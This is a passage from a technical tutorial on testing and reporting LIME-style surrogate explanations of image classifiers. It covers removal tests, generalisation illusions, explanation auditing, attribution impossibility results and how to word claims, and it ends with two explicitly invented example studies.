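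Wang and Lu (*Inference Dynamics*, 2026) construct image pairs of this kind from two datasets designed to contain shortcuts. In Waterbirds, the type of bird correlates with a land or water background. In UrbanCars, the type of car correlates with both the scene and a second object. Wang and Lu keep the bird or car fixed, remove or replace the shortcut, and measure how much the score of the originally predicted class falls. The label need not change, since a cue can affect the score without determining the label. They discard pairs with visible editing artefacts or unintended changes to the rest of the image.

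They also discard pairs in which the score falls by less than a threshold, in order to follow influential cues through the network. Anyone testing a surrogate should keep those pairs, since they are the ones that would contradict it.

Wang and Lu run an original image and a version with the cue edited through the network, then copy the internal values at the cue's location from the edited run into the original run. In early layers, this reproduces most of the change in score. In later layers, it has little effect, which they call evidence lock-in. By then the cue has also influenced values elsewhere in the feature maps. The claim in their paper's title that classifiers keep using visual cues after they are removed refers to this kind of removal, inside the network. A removal test should edit the input image, because blanking a region's location in a deep layer can make an important region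 appear irrelevant.

A realistic edit, such as inpainting, may also remove a cue more completely than a flat colour does. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019), which introduced LIME-G, found that classifiers recognised the main object about three times as well when it was blurred or greyed out as when it was inpainted.

Every edit to an image also adds something. If a beach replaces the snow, the change in score is the effect of the snow minus the effect of the beach, so averaging over several backgrounds is safer. An older method, prediction difference analysis, averages over the likely contents of a patch given the rest of the image, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that this requires a model of those contents.

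Some claims can't be tested by masking regions. A weighted sum over regions has no term for how the regions are arranged, so it can't show whether the network uses an object's overall shape. The BagNet paper tested this by turning photographs into textures, which scrambles the shapes but preserves local detail. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%.

### Other images

A LIME surrogate describes how the classifier behaves on one photograph, but people usually draw a broader conclusion from it, such as "the classifier uses snow", which implies predictions about other photographs. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how networks train, recommends testing such predictions on data where the supposed mechanism still works but competing shortcuts do not. For the wolf classifier, this means huskies on snow and wolves on grass.

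*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) shows why testing on familiar data is not enough. The researchers trained small transformers to predict closing brackets in nested sequences with 20 types of bracket. A transformer's attention compares vectors at different positions to determine where each position gets its information. The researchers simplified these vectors by projecting them onto a few main directions or by replacing each with the centre of its cluster.

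With four directions, the simplified model made almost the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket structures. On new structures, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often made different predictions. Another simplification forced each position to attend to only one other position. On sequences nested more deeply than those in training, the resulting model was slightly more accurate than the original, which scored about 75%. A simplified model can therefore make the network look worse or better at generalising than it is.

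They found a similar gap in larger transformers trained to complete Java code. The simplified models agreed less with the originals on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. But there was no clear gap on more deeply nested Java.

Friedman and colleagues suggest that the simplifications keep the features that vary most in familiar data and lose weaker ones that matter in other data. A linear surrogate fitted by least squares tends to do the same, because leaving out a cue that rarely affects the output in the sampled images adds little to the error.

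None of these networks processed images, and the simplifications were not linear surrogates, but a later test on vision models had similar results. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) examined models that translate a trained network's features into scores for named concepts and predict from those scores. It found that these models were less faithful when the images used to identify the concepts differed more from those of the final task. Errors in the automatically generated concept labels also correlated with the network's internal activations. Because such errors are systematic, using more images of the same kind would not average them out.

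### Retrained copies and other architectures

*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* compares explanations across retrained copies and across architectures. The researchers studied what makes an AI-generated image look authentic to people, using 1,367 images that 25 participants had rated separately for authenticity and quality.

They froze six pretrained networks and trained a small regression head on each to predict the authenticity ratings. They repeated this ten times per architecture with different random starts and data splits. For LIME, they divided each image into up to 150 superpixels and made 1,200 masked copies of it, keeping each superpixel with probability 0.7 and filling the masked ones with the image's average colour.

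| Network | Correlation with authenticity ratings | The same, after accounting for quality | Average R² of LIME | Correlation between LIME maps of the ten copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Barlow Twins | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| VGG19 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| VGG16 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| ResNet152 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.86 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.76 |

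Barlow Twins is a ResNet-50 trained on unlabelled images. The locality-weighted R² for individual fits ranged from 0.21 to 0.82. The researchers call the fit moderate and advise caution, but even these figures may be too high, because they do not mention testing on held-out masks. If they scored the surrogates on the masks used for fitting, an R² of 0.44 with 150 superpixels would correspond to about 0.27 on new masks, even if all masks were weighted equally.

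The surrogates fitted the two VGG networks best, which is consistent with the weaker interactions that the BagNet paper found in VGG-16. But the VGG predictions were almost unrelated to authenticity once the researchers accounted for quality. Even a perfect surrogate of VGG-16 would therefore mostly explain what the network treats as image quality.

#### Agreement within an architecture

The LIME maps of the ten copies agreed well overall, although their top 5% of pixels overlapped by only 0.39 to 0.52. The copies shared the same frozen network and differed only in the head, so their agreement does not show whether the maps would still agree after retraining the whole network. The study cites work by Watson and colleagues in which full networks of the same architecture, trained from different random starts, produced different explanations.

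The researchers also pruned each network before making the maps, removing feature maps to reduce the prediction error on the same images they then explained. Pruning raised the correlation with the ratings from 0.62 to 0.80 for Barlow Twins. The maps therefore describe somewhat different networks from the ones whose accuracy is listed in the table.

#### Agreement across architectures

LIME maps from different architectures correlated weakly overall, and most strongly between the two VGG networks. Grad-CAM heatmaps agreed moderately. A third method, which masks small squares around each pixel, gave correlations near zero except between the VGG networks (0.35). For LIME and Grad-CAM, the researchers averaged each architecture's ten maps before comparing architectures, so random variation between copies is unlikely to explain why the LIME maps agreed weakly. For the third method, they used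 only one copy per architecture to save computing time, so this variation may have lowered the correlations.

Maps can agree weakly and still be correct. Suppose regions 1 and 4 of a strip always appear together in the data. One network outputs $x_1$ and another outputs $x_4$, so they are equally accurate. Their surrogates have weights of (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1), and each fits its own network perfectly, but the correlation between the two maps is −0.33.

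Neither map can show which region matters in the data or which one a person would look at. Even if the maps had agreed, they would not have shown this, because networks trained on similar photographs can learn the same shortcut. Editing images so that only one of the regions appears would show which region each network uses. Finding out what people use requires an experiment with people.

The six networks differed in accuracy, so some of the disagreement may come from the weaker ones. DenseNet161 and Barlow Twins make a fairer comparison because they predicted the ratings about equally well before pruning. Even these two differed in how much of their accuracy remained after accounting for quality.

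Averaging the predictions of all 60 networks raised the correlation with the ratings to 0.73. LIME surrogates of this ensemble had an R² of about 0.6 to 0.7, but their maps had a correlation of only 0.5 to 0.6 with maps made by masking small squares of the image. The researchers conclude that LIME is not a viable surrogate for the ensemble. I think this is too strong, because the two maps can differ even if both are correct. Masking a square tests one patch of an otherwise intact image, while LIME averages over images with about 30% of their regions missing.

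A map can also pass a removal test on a network it does not describe. The BagNet paper masked the 100 small patches that a BagNet ranked highest and measured the effect on other networks. For ResNet-50, the average probability of the leading class fell to 0.26 with the best BagNet ranking. The best of four methods that used ResNet-50's own gradients or activations reduced it only to 0.38. A removal test meant to show that a surrogate describes a particular network should therefore include maps from other networks for comparison.

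### Auditing explanations from outside

All these tests require running the network on images the tester chooses, but a job applicant or a consumer group may see only a company's decisions and the explanations that came with them. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies how many such cases an outsider needs in order to check whether the explanations match the decisions.

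In their framework, each explanation consists of a simple classifier and the region of inputs where it is supposed to apply. The local loss is the fraction of real cases in that region on which the simple classifier and the actual one disagree. The auditor has to estimate how often this loss exceeds a chosen threshold, using only randomly drawn cases.

The number of cases an auditor needs depends on the locality $\lambda$, the smallest share of real cases that any explanation's region contains. To check an explanation, an auditor needs several cases from its region. If the region contains one case in a million, a sample of a million cases includes only one of them on average. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of cases needed can grow almost in proportion to $1/\lambda$, and that an auditor can succeed with a number that grows at this rate, up to logarithmic factors.

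A small neighbourhood makes a linear explanation more accurate but harder to audit. One example is data on three concentric spheres, where the classifier gives one label to the inner and outer spheres and another to the middle sphere. For a point on the outer sphere, any linear explanation over a ball either has a local loss of at least 1/6 or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the data, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. In 20 dimensions, this is less than a billionth of the data.

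The lower bound is a worst-case result. For any given auditor, some classifier and some set of explanations will defeat it, but other sets may not. The theorems also cover only classifiers with two labels, and Shapley values do not fit the framework. For images, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg argue from examples that the regions are tiny, without measuring them. Their claim is plausible for LIME, since hardly any real photograph is a copy of another with some superpixels greyed out.

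Access to the network removes this obstacle, because an auditor who can submit masked copies does not have to wait for suitable cases to turn up. With 1,000 random masks, the standard error of the estimated disagreement rate for one image is at most 1.6 percentage points, however rare such images are among real photographs. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore recommend giving third-party auditors more access to the model. They also stress that a low local loss is necessary but not sufficient for trusting an explanation, because a company could still provide explanations that match its decisions locally and mislead in some other way.

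## Writing down what the surrogate does and does not show

After testing a surrogate, a researcher reports the result to people who will not see the masks or run the network, so the wording has to show which kind of claim the evidence supports. "The classifier relies on the snow" could describe the surrogate's weight for snow in one photograph, an average over a thousand photographs, or a guess about how the network works inside.

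### The parts of a statement

A statement that someone else can check gives:

- the trained network and the formula for the scalar target
- the input units and what replaces a masked one
- the sampling distribution, including the keep probability, any locality weights and the number of masks
- the R² on held-out masks, with its spread over images
- the tests that the surrogate passed and those it failed
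- the claim, and the images it covers

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) recommends starting from the estimand, the quantity that would answer the question if someone could compute it exactly. For a surrogate's weight, the first three items on the list define the estimand, so changing any of them changes the question, not just the accuracy of the answer. In the four-region network, region 2 has a weight of 0.5 at a keep probability of 0.5 and 1.62 at 0.9. Both are correct, but a reader can't interpret either if the report omits the keep probability.

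The spread of R² matters because the surrogate can predict almost nothing on some photographs even when the median is high. In the study of authenticity ratings, the R² of individual LIME fits ranged from 0.21 to 0.82. A claim about one photograph should therefore be reported with the R² for that photograph.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose judging an explanation by how well its scores match measured effects, how much behaviour it covers, how stable it is, whether the parts it names are necessary and sufficient, and whether it helps people predict or repair the model. They recommend reporting all five results, including the unfavourable ones. They acknowledge that this takes a lot of resources and that thresholds for success may have no theoretical basis. For a surrogate over regions,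 only the last test is resource-intensive, because it requires a study with people.

### Matching claims to evidence

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Example from the four-region network |
|---|---|---|
| An average effect on the sampled inputs | The weight, its standard error and the sampling distribution | Region 2 raises the output by 0.5 on average over uniform masks |
| An effect on this image | One more run of the network | Masking region 2 of the intact strip lowers the output from 2 to 0 |
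| Reliance on a region | Removals with several replacements, compared with random regions of the same size | The output falls whatever replaces region 2 |
| No reliance on a region | Every mask, or a stated search that found no effect | False for region 2, which matters in three of the eight states of the other regions |
| The order or mechanism of computation | Changes to values inside the network | The first layer responds to pairs of regions |
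| A fact about the world | Data about the world | Region 2 helps to predict the true label of a strip |

A claim about an average effect can be correct even if the surrogate fits badly. With independent masks that count equally, the least-squares weight equals that average effect, whatever the R². A low R² means this average is a poor guide to any particular mask.

Joshi and colleagues assess claims about effects on a single input using computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder, whose rungs are associations, effects of interventions, and counterfactuals about what would have happened in one particular case. Evidence from one rung does not support claims on the next. The researchers consider counterfactual claims about language models largely unverifiable without controlled data. The effect of masking part of an image is easier to check, because anyone can mask region 2 and run the network again.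 A claim such as "without the snow, the network would have said husky" is harder to check, because someone has to decide what the scene would look like without snow.

Joshi and colleagues also give examples of wording. If changing a language model's internal values changes how often it refuses requests, a researcher may say that the intervention changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that those values are "the" refusal mechanism. Similarly, removal tests can support the claim "masking the snow lowers the wolf score with each of the three replacements tested", which is more limited than "the network uses snow".

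#### A weight of zero

Suppose a network's output over three regions is

$$f=3x_3+|x_1-x_2|$$

The last term is 1 if exactly one of regions 1 and 2 is intact, and two ReLUs are enough to compute it. On uniform masks, the best additive surrogate is $0.5+3x_3$, with an R² of 0.9. Regions 1 and 2 have weights and Shapley values of 0, even though masking or restoring either one always changes the output by 1.

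A high R² does limit how much such a region can matter. On uniform masks, a region with zero weight in the best surrogate can change the output by a root mean square of up to $2\sqrt{1-R^2}$ standard deviations. This is 0.63 standard deviations at an R² of 0.9, which the example reaches, and 0.2 at an R² of 0.99.

With few regions, a researcher can run every mask and see whether masking a given region ever changes the score under that replacement. With 60 regions there are too many masks to run, but the researcher can mask and restore the region in many random contexts and report the largest change. If 1,000 contexts produce no change above a chosen size, such changes occur in fewer than about 0.3% of contexts, with 95% confidence. Others can check a claim like "Masking region 7 never changed the score by more than 0.1 in 1,000 random contexts", which they can't do with "the network ignores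 region 7".

### When attributions do no better than guessing

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that eligibility criteria had no effect on survival. The paper proves that such inferences can fail for any attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the network's output for the input minus its average output over a baseline, such as a black image. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of its features, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties.

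The theorem is about predicting how the output responds when one feature changes near its present value. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.8 and the baseline is black. Network A outputs 1.25 times the brightness. Network B's output rises from 0 at black to 1.5 at a brightness of 0.6, then falls, passing through 1 at 0.8. Both networks output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the pixel's actual brightness, so any complete method gives the pixel an attribution of 1 in both. But a slight increase in brightness raises A's output and lowers B's.

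The general result needs two assumptions. The feature must be able to vary continuously around its present value, with some of the baseline outside that neighbourhood. The class of possible models must also include functions that behave in any chosen way near the input and consist of two linear pieces elsewhere, a condition that ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy. Then, for any two candidate behaviours, there are two models, one with each behaviour, that have the same attribution. If a rule for telling the behaviours apart is right with probability $q$ for every model with one behaviour, it is right with probability at most $1-q$ for some model with the other, so no rule can guarantee better accuracy than a coin flip for both behaviours.

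This is a worst case over all models in the class, and training might produce easier ones. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten convolutional networks on each of three collections of small images. They tested whether attributions predicted the effects of changing a single pixel by up to 10% of its range. Shapley values and integrated gradients performed close to chance, as did plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME. The failure of plain gradients suggests that completeness was not the only problem. Single pixels may matter too little in these networks, and when the changes were smaller, the output sometimes stayed the same at the computer's precision. The study's version of LIME also added noise to pixels instead of masking superpixels.

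The theorem does not directly cover regions that are either kept or masked, because a mask entry has only two values. A similar failure still occurs in that case. In the earlier example, one network requires both of two regions and the other requires either one, but their Shapley values are identical.

The theorem here concerns what a user can infer from an attribution, while the result of You et al. on additive explanations concerns the total error over all sets of regions, so neither is simply stronger. You et al. call their result bleaker because it holds for very simple functions, not only for a rich class of models.

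Bilodeau and colleagues' way out is to query the network directly. Suppose a user wants to know whether changing a feature within a range $\delta$ can change the output by at least $\varepsilon$, and the output changes by at most $L$ per unit of the feature. With $n$ random queries, a simple test never raises a false alarm and detects a real effect with probability

$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

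For $\varepsilon=0.01$, $\delta=0.05$ and $L=1$, five queries give a probability of 92%. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, and is roughly 20,000 for ten features by the paper's estimate. Running that many is still feasible for most image classifiers, but the user has to state the question exactly before running anything.

### Mechanisms and facts about the world

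A surrogate's weights connect inputs to an output, so they cannot show the steps in between. The first layer of the four-region network responds to neighbouring pairs. The formula with two (1, 2, 1) filters, each followed by a ReLU, gives the same output for every strip without computing responses to pairs. The network and the formula therefore have the same surrogates under every choice of masks, so no surrogate can show that the network detects pairs first.

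Barez and colleagues call the general difficulty the proxy fidelity problem. Researchers often study a network through a more readable proxy, such as a sparse autoencoder, which approximates a layer's activity with a small number of learned features. A proxy can reproduce a network's behaviour by a different computation, so it may contain features that the network lacks. It may also miss mechanisms that the network has. If researchers look for signs of deception in a proxy and find none, they can report only that they found none in the proxy.

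Both errors occur in the surrogate of the four-region network. It includes a constant effect for region 2 that the network does not have, and it omits the network's joint effect of regions 2 and 3.

The survey discusses interchange interventions as one remedy. The researcher copies an internal value from one run into another and checks whether the output changes as the proposed mechanism predicts. In the two-layer version, the researcher can copy the middle first-layer value from a run with region 2 masked into a run on the intact strip. The output then falls from 2 to 0, as expected if the second layer depends on the pair formed by regions 2 and 3. The version without pairs has no such value to copy.

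Claims about the world need evidence from outside the network. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, distinguishes how an explanation represents a model from how the model represents the world. For example, Eshbaugh's insurance surrogate matched its network well but predicted actual costs worse than an ordinary regression did. Even a perfect surrogate of a wolf classifier would repeat the classifier's mistakes about wolves.

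### Does an approximation deserve to be called an explanation?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong", because if a surrogate matched the network perfectly, nobody would need the network. If the surrogate agrees with the network 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, so a user can trust neither the explanations nor the network.

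An R² of 0.9 does not imply this kind of agreement. The surrogate $0.5+3x_3$ is off by 0.5 on every one of the eight masks, so it never matches the network exactly. But if the network accepts an image when its output is at least 2, the surrogate makes the same decision on every mask. If the network accepts only outputs above 3, the two disagree on a quarter of the masks. Rudin's argument therefore depends on how often the two agree on the actual decision, which R² does not measure. Her worry about not knowing where a surrogate is wrong applies mainly to people who can't run the network, since anyone else can check a particular mask directly.

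Rudin also notes that an accurate surrogate can use different features from the original model. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending, and concluded that the score depended on race. Rudin replies that race correlates with age and criminal history, so the linear model could give weight to race even if COMPAS did not use it. Similarly, a pixel surrogate fitted to natural photographs can give weight to pixels that the network does not use. Masking regions independently at random prevents this for regions, because a region that never affects the network then has a weight of zero apart from sampling noise.

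Her preferred solution is an interpretable model. She reports that a three-rule model based on age and past offences predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which takes more than 130 factors. She acknowledges that deep learning has brought large gains in computer vision, but argues that some forms of interpretability can be built into vision models without making them less accurate. Additivity over patches does not seem to be one of those forms, at least for the additive bird classifiers described earlier, which were much less accurate than an ordinary ResNet.

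Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, argues that a surrogate can give real understanding of a network even though it computes a different function and matches the network imperfectly. The ideal gas law falsely assumes that molecules do not interact, but it still helps people understand how pressure depends on volume and temperature. He argues that LIME works in the same way: it simplifies the network, marks unimportant features by setting them to zero, and focuses attention on the patterns that matter to the user.

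In the example with an R² of 0.9, the simplification works, but the zeros are misleading because they mark regions 1 and 2 as unimportant when each can change the output a third as much as region 3 can. Fleisher says that LIME's zeros apply only to small changes around the original input, but default LIME mostly describes half-masked images, which are large changes.

Sullivan replies to both sides that a distortion can be acceptable for one purpose and not for another. To save computation, a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution assumed that deposits from roads spread only 5 km. This led the model to attribute too much of the pollution to farms, and the modellers later removed the assumption. For explanations that claim to identify what made the difference to a decision, she proposes an elimination test, in which removing any combination of the supposedly irrelevant features must leave the decision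 unchanged.

The three-region network shows why the test covers every combination. The output is 3 on the intact image. Masking regions 1 and 2 together leaves it at 3, so masking everything except the top region would suggest that neither matters. Masking region 1 alone raises the output to 4. If the network accepts outputs of at least 2, the surrogate passes the elimination test on this image. If it accepts only outputs above 3, the surrogate fails, because masking region 1 changes a rejection into an acceptance.

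A surrogate with an R² of 0.9 can be a useful idealisation for one decision and misleading for another. This supports Fleisher's claim that imperfect fidelity is no objection in principle. He adds that successful uses may be rare at present, partly because LIME and Shapley explanations often disagree. Sullivan goes further, arguing that both methods are at risk of failing as idealisations.

Rudin suggests calling most of these outputs "summaries of predictions" or "trends", which is practical whichever side is right. A surrogate's weight is such a summary. Sullivan notes that the gas law works partly because physicists know where it departs from reality. Readers of a LIME picture usually don't know where it departs from the network, so the accompanying text has to tell them.

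### Two model statements

The two studies below are invented, and all their figures are illustrative. A common way to report the first would be: "LIME proves that the AI recognises wolves by the snow and not by the animal." The evidence would support this statement instead:

> This result concerns one ResNet-50 that distinguishes wolves from huskies. The target is its raw wolf score minus its raw husky score. The sample is 80 snowy test photographs that the network labels as wolves. Each photograph has about 50 superpixels, and masking a superpixel replaces it with its average colour. Each fit used 2,000 equally weighted masks, a keep probability of 0.5 and no penalty. On 500 new masks per photograph, the median R² was 0.71. The middle half of the photographs ranged from 0.60 to 0.79, and four were below 0.3. Masking the snow lowered the target more than masking random superpixels of the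 same total area in 61 photographs. Replacing the snow with an inpainted meadow lowered the target in 58 photographs and changed the label to husky in 19. Masking with grey instead of the average colour changed the top superpixel in 23 photographs. In most of the 80 photographs, the network's preference for wolf over husky depends partly on the snow.

"Proves" is too strong because the top superpixel depended on the masking colour in 23 photographs. "The AI" could mean any system, but the result is about one trained network. "By the snow" implies that snow decides the label, but the label changed in only 19 of 80 photographs. "Not by the animal" implies that the network does not rely on the animal, which none of the tests examined.

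The second study concerns a segmentation network. The overstatement would be: "The U-Net uses the spine as a landmark to locate the kidney and ignores the bowel (R² = 0.83)." A sound version is:

> This result concerns one U-Net that outlines the left kidney in CT slices, tested on 60 slices from 60 patients. The target is the raw kidney score minus the raw background score, averaged over the area the network outlined in the intact slice. The inputs are 40 regular blocks, and masking a block replaces it with the average density of soft tissue. Each fit used 1,500 masks with a keep probability of 0.7, equal weights and no penalty. On 500 new masks per slice, the median R² was 0.83, and the middle half of the slices ranged from 0.74 to 0.89. Separate surrogates for small areas of the output had a median R² of 0.78 inside the kidney and 0.41 along its outline. In 47 slices, masking the spine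 lowered the target more than masking random blocks of the same total area. When air replaced the masked blocks, the spine's weight changed sign in 14 slices. In most of these slices, masking the spine with soft-tissue density lowers the kidney score inside the original outline. The target excludes anything the network adds outside that outline.

The phrase "as a landmark" describes a mechanism, but the study did not change any values inside the network to test this. "Ignores the bowel" is based on weights near zero. The R² of 0.83 measures only how well the surrogate predicts the target on masked slices, so putting it in brackets after the sentence makes it look like evidence for both claims.

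"To locate" is too strong because we can't tell from the target whether a kidney outline has moved or faded. A claim about position would need a target like the left-minus-right score in the example of the object that changes place.
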